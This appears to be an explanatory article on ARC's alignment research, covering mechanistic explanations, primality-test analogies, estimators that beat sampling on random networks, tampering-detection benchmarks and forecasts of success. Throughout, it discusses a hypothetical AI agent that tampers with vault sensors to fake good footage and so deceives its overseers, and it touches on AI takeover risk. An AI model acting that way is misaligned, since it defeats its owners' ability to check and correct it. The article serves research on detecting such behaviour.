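Checking a new picture requires an explanation of the old ones, so the owners can run the check only if someone can find that explanation in practice. In 2022 ARC divided its plan into three steps: define what an explanation is, find explanations of important behaviours, and check new cases against them. It expected all three to be very difficult, but it saw the second as the main technical risk because it had no simple argument that finding the explanations was possible.

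### Searching while the model trains

Researchers may be able to find such explanations because training is itself a search, guided by a loss that is easy to calculate. If they had an exact definition of an explanation and a program that could check one, they could search for explanations in the same way, perhaps while the model was still training.

The time needed to find an explanation depends on its length. ARC considers GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, and a simple behaviour, such as the words "happy" and "smile" tending to appear together. If explaining this behaviour never takes more than 175 billion numbers, a program searching at random would take no longer to find the explanation than to find GPT-3's weights, though an explanation of that length would be far too long for a person to read.

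Real training improves a model gradually, so the argument has to hold at each step. Suppose a program tries small random changes to the weights and keeps the ones that lower the loss. After each change to the model, the program must be able to update the explanation with a change no larger than the one to the model. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but ARC thought an argument that worked for random changes would probably also work for gradient descent.

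An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. A description of the Game of Life takes perhaps 200 bits, but the cause of a correlation between two sensors might be a pattern of 250 cells. There are 2^250 patterns of that size and 2^200 descriptions of 200 bits, so a blind search for the pattern could take about a quadrillion times as long as a blind search for the rules. The gap has no upper limit, because simple rules can produce patterns of any size.

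ARC's revised argument also includes the computation needed to run the model. A pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it turns up often, which requires the model to simulate enough random cells. In the two-sensor example, a glider had about a one in 25,000 chance of starting at a given cell. A program that examined random arrangements would therefore find a glider after about 25,000 tries, which takes little computation compared with simulating a large grid for 1,000 steps.

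ARC conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more effort than finding the model and running it. For a vault agent, this would also cover tricks that are not stored in the weights. If the agent discovers a defence by trying out thousands of plans during a robbery, the search for an explanation of why it works could use as much computing power as the agent did. In 2022 the conjecture had little direct support, but ARC thought it looked plausible and had found no clear counterexample.

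Alignment researchers often can't define what they are looking for, so ARC argued that a search with an exact target is an improvement. This was its answer to the possible objection that it had only moved the whole difficulty of alignment into one step. An exact target would also let people who study neural networks by hand measure their success, even if no automatic search worked in every case.

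### When no test can tell two mechanisms apart

Even a search that needs little compute would fail if there were nothing to find. Suppose no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish a diamond that stayed in the vault from a faked picture of one. Training a model on perfectly labelled examples of both would not help, because training can't find a program that doesn't exist. The predictor could still forecast faked footage correctly, but there would be no practical way to tell from its computation that the footage was fake. ARC considers this a deeper problem than ELK, since in a sense the model would have no latent knowledge to elicit.

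The closest example ARC has found comes from testing whether a number is prime. The Fermat test takes a number *n*, picks a random smaller number *a*, and divides *a*^*n* by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes. For *n* = 7 and *a* = 2, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For *n* = 15 and the same *a*, 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails. Almost every number that passes is prime, and repeating the test with another *a* catches most of the exceptions.

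A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, we can use a fact about any prime *p*: if *a* isn't a multiple of *p*, dividing *a*^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. The same holds if the exponent is any multiple of *p* − 1. For 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So *a*^560 leaves a remainder of 1 for each of the three primes that doesn't divide *a*. Multiplying by *a* once more shows that *a*^561 leaves the same remainder as *a* for all three primes, and therefore for 561.

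A prime passes because it has no smaller factors. The number 561 does have them, but three lucky divisions hide them from the test. ARC compares this with the two ways of getting a good picture:

| Testing numbers | Guarding the vault |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera |
| The number is prime | The diamond is there |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Somebody has tampered with the sensors |
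| A program searches for a number that passes and meets another condition | A program searches for a practical plan that leads to good footage |

Random numbers that pass the primality test are nearly always prime, but adding a condition to the search can change this. No multiple of 3 above 100 is prime, so if we search only those, the first number that passes, 561, is not prime. In the vault, the extra condition could be that a very capable robber is at the door. If hardly any honest defence works against that robber, most plans that produce good footage will involve tampering.

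Better tests can distinguish 561 from a prime. The Rabin–Miller test also checks smaller powers of *a*, halving the exponent each time. If *n* is prime, a number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 must itself leave a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1. For 561 and *a* = 2, both 2^560 and 2^280 leave a remainder of 1, but 2^140, whose square is 2^280, leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime. Another test, a randomised version of a method called AKS, does a similar calculation with polynomials and also detects Carmichael numbers.

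Primality is therefore not a real counterexample. In 2022 ARC knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms could produce the same result and nobody could efficiently tell which one had. But the better primality tests came from people who understood number theory, and by ARC's account nobody had them until the 1970s, long after the Fermat test. Training might likewise produce a predictor that resembles the Fermat test without producing the better test that the predictor's owners need.

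ARC would like a way to turn the weaker test into a stronger one automatically. For example, a short instruction might specify which parts of the Fermat test to randomise. If the instruction took fewer parameters than the test itself, a program could plausibly find it as quickly as it found the test. ARC saw no obvious instruction like this, but thought one might exist, especially for AKS.

Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms can be told apart" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. A theorem about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics, which makes it unlikely to be true. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for the claim, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for other researchers to look for counterexamples.

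If the theorem is false, the problem affects far more than ARC's plan. The reporter from the 2021 proposal could not learn to answer truthfully, and people studying the predictor's internals could not recognise tampering. ARC suggested making the sensors robust enough that random actions would never fool them. A successful tampering plan would then have to come from an algorithm aimed at tampering, and ARC hoped such an algorithm would contain what the owners need to recognise tampering. The owners could also try to make tampering harder than guarding the diamond. But ARC finds it frightening to rely on this when the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could, and only the physical balance of power stops them.

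### Matching random sampling

Until 2025, ARC had no particular standard for deciding when a mechanistic estimate was good enough. Its goal of competing with random sampling provided one. ARC calls the belief behind this goal the matching sampling principle.

According to the principle, every network has an explanation π that lets an estimator G match sampling, and π is no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the network's weights. For every error tolerance ε, G takes about as long as 1/ε² random runs, and its squared error across random contexts is no larger than theirs. The same limit on length keeps an explanation of the vault from simply stating the success rate.

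G also has to be mechanistic, so it cannot assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose a rough calculation puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that G tries. If there are 2^*n* possible inputs, G should raise its estimate only to 100/2^*n*, while sampling would give 1. G needs an explanation of why the network keeps outputting 1 before it can raise its estimate to 1.

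ARC gives an example of how such an estimator could do as well as sampling. A circuit has 100 yes/no inputs, and a simple calculation predicts that it will output 1 half the time. The true figure is 49%, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same input, and π can describe the connection. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to identify those ten inputs, and G can get the exact answer by trying every combination, with about a tenth of the work that sampling takes.

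If G had time for only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling, because there is nothing more to explain. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in general. It expects an estimator that can do this for all networks to do much better than sampling on trained ones, which have a lot of structure.

The principle concerns only whether a good explanation exists, which doesn't help the owners if they can't find it. ARC's "train and explain" version therefore adds a time limit. Let T be a training procedure that turns a string *s* of random choices, such as the starting weights and the selection of examples, into a trained network T(*s*). For every T there should be an explaining procedure E that turns the same choices into an explanation E(*s*), with

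Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The explaining procedure can follow each step of training because it receives the same random choices. The error bound stays the same, except that it also averages over *s*.

This version is closer to what the owners need, but it may still not be enough. The O allows any fixed multiple of the training time, so a procedure that took 50 times as long as training would satisfy the formula but be far too slow to be practical. A bound that holds on average over many training runs could also fail for the owners' particular agent.

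### Results on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started with problems that involve no learning. It found estimators that compete with sampling for three quantities: the chance that a random point lies on the right side of many random planes, the chance that a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random grid of +1s and −1s. It has since developed fairly general methods for problems of this kind.

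The main result on neural networks is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For networks with random weights and *n* units in every layer, the researchers estimated the average output on random inputs that follow a bell curve, using a version of cumulant propagation that tracks groups of up to K values. They proved that, for polynomial activation functions and a small enough error tolerance, their best version needs about *n*/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε², whereas sampling needs about *n*²/ε².

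The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256 units and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with five sets of random weights for each combination. Running each network on about 17 billion random inputs gave the true averages. The table compares the best versions of the method with sampling at width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy compared with sampling |
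|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks groups of four values |

They also compared the method with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The method is weaker on deeper networks. The researchers conjecture that, for L hidden layers, the relative squared error is at most proportional to (L/*n*)^K. With K = 3, doubling the depth at the same width would make this limit eight times as large. Without two corrections for groups that include the same unit more than once, the error no longer shrank as the networks grew wider.

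The results on rare events are more relevant to the vault, because its owners want to know how likely tampering is even if it never occurs in a test. The researchers estimated how often a value inside the network would exceed 3. With a computing budget of 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. With a similar budget, the new method had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. It beat every baseline until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

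The researchers also used their estimates to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random networks and the smaller network stopped being random as it learned. ARC adds that its estimator often takes longer to run than sampling, despite using fewer operations, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

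ARC has since invited outsiders to improve on these methods. The contest described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, again for random networks.

### Networks that have learned something

ARC chose a network with one very wide hidden layer for its first serious attempt at trained networks. Training adjusts only the second layer of weights and leaves the first random. Cumulant propagation may fail on this network because it ignores connections within large groups of values, and training can make those connections important.

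ARC instead approximates the network's calculation, up to its final step, with a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation π contains the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes a program could learn during training. To get the average output, the estimator must add up an infinite series of terms that depend on these coefficients. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are large but not enormous.

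For networks with more trained layers, ARC hopes that a compressed description of the weights can serve as the explanation. Michael Winer, who wrote ARC's 2026 overview, uses the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed would be enough to reproduce AlphaZero's weights, but running it would mean repeating the entire training. Winer suggests that an explanation might add a series of longer programs, each of which takes less time to run.

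These ideas are tentative. ARC notes that a network might begin by putting its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The explanation might then have to compress the function's output instead of the weights. Winer calls many of ARC's ideas about structure half-baked. Finding good small examples would be a major success, but continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

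ARC's AlgZoo collection contains very small networks trained on exactly defined tasks. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC said that explaining these networks would be a huge milestone. A reader offered an analysis of a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The analysis and sampling both gave an accuracy of 0.953019. But even with a million fresh samples, chance would typically shift the measured accuracy by about 0.0002. Agreement to six decimal places therefore suggests that the analysis got its figure by sorting the errors in one sample, not by deducing it from the weights alone.

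A vault agent would be much harder to explain than any of these systems:

| What ARC has studied | How far it has got | What a vault agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Random planes, formulas and grids of numbers | Estimators that compete with sampling | A neural network |
| Wide networks with random weights | Estimates that beat sampling at moderate depths | Learned weights, real camera footage and a world that responds to actions |
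| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | A candidate explanation, but no efficient general way to use it | Many layers, all of them trained |
| Very small networks trained on exact tasks | An almost exact account of one with ten weights | Vastly more weights, and knowledge learned from real data |

### Tests on tampered measurements

Other researchers have tested whether they can detect tampering without a theory of explanations. The 2023 benchmark by Roger and colleagues consists of four text datasets in which a language model predicts several measurements of some outcome. A detector has to find the cases where every measurement indicates success although the outcome did not occur. The researchers know what happened in each case, so they can score the detector's answers.

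Roger and colleagues' methods did better than simple baselines on most datasets but did not reach the highest possible score. One baseline fine-tunes the model on trusted cases, in which the measurements are accurate, and then applies it to the others. Researchers have proposed other simple detectors that use a network's internal values. One fits a bell curve to the values from trusted cases and flags a new case if its values are very unlikely under that curve. Another trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the values, and flags cases that this network reconstructs badly. Neither method requires an explanation of the network, so a detector that uses explanations would have to beat both to be worth the extra effort.

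A detector's success may also depend on whether people can check difficult cases. If they can do so with enough effort, they can build a trusted set as varied as the later cases, and the detector only has to catch rare exceptions. The vault's owners can't check the most difficult cases, so their detector would have to learn from robberies people understand and then work on ones nobody can follow.

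The benchmark uses text and short programs, including the two that represent the vault as a list. Neither the benchmark nor ARC's work on random networks and the AlgZoo models uses the miniature grid vault that ARC proposed in 2022.

### How likely ARC is to succeed

All of ARC's work relies on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that a surprising mathematical fact always has a reason that somebody could point out. A neural network is a mathematical object, so its surprising behaviour should have reasons too. For instance, if a network's average output is very different from what ARC's estimator for random networks gives, something about the structure of its weights must explain the difference.

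Matolcsi finds the principle dubious even in mathematics. One possible counterexample concerns square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. According to the Hadamard conjecture, such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of four. In 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but researchers at ARC could not find a simple reason for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture was false or that it had a simple explanation nobody had found.

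Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, at first rejected ARC's plan to develop one formal language for both proofs and statistical arguments. Vaintrob considered these entirely separate. Simple statistical models often give good answers in mathematics, as they do for the twin primes, but Vaintrob saw no reason to conclude that a single system could combine them with logic. Vaintrob accused ARC of defending the first, modest claim while pursuing the second, much bolder one.

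A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later changed Vaintrob's mind, through an argument about circuits with surprising behaviour. Suppose a circuit has 20 yes/no inputs and five outputs, and never outputs five zeros. The probability that a function chosen at random would have this property is (31/32)^1,048,576, or less than one in 10^14,000. Circuits have this property far more often, and usually for a reason. The last output might always be 1, or the circuit might output five zeros only if it finds a counterexample to a true theorem. A full account of why circuits have this property would therefore need both statistical models and proofs.

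Vaintrob now thinks ARC has identified an interesting kind of question, but still has reservations. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key. Vaintrob also thought ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show that heuristic arguments are a productive field, and recommended that ARC spend less time on universal questions about logic and more on particular systems.

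Forecasts for ARC's plan range from about 0% to 20%, though they don't all concern the same event.

| Source of the forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2022 | A theorem about telling mechanisms apart is true and is enough to rule out sensor tampering | About 20% |
| ARC staff, according to Matolcsi in 2025 | ARC's ambitious plans succeed | 10–20% |
| Matolcsi, 2025 | ARC's ambitious plans succeed | About 0% |
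| Christiano, 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete | About 10% |

Matolcsi worried that a figure near zero might sound overconfident. But the stakes were so high that even a small chance of success would have been a reason to keep working at ARC, so Matolcsi decided to judge the plan directly. Matolcsi thought ARC had a decent chance of discovering a useful technique along the way, which the 0% forecast doesn't cover.

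In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena at less than 50%. Full success would also require ARC to handle models trained on real-world data and answer questions that sampling can't. Including smaller benefits, Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
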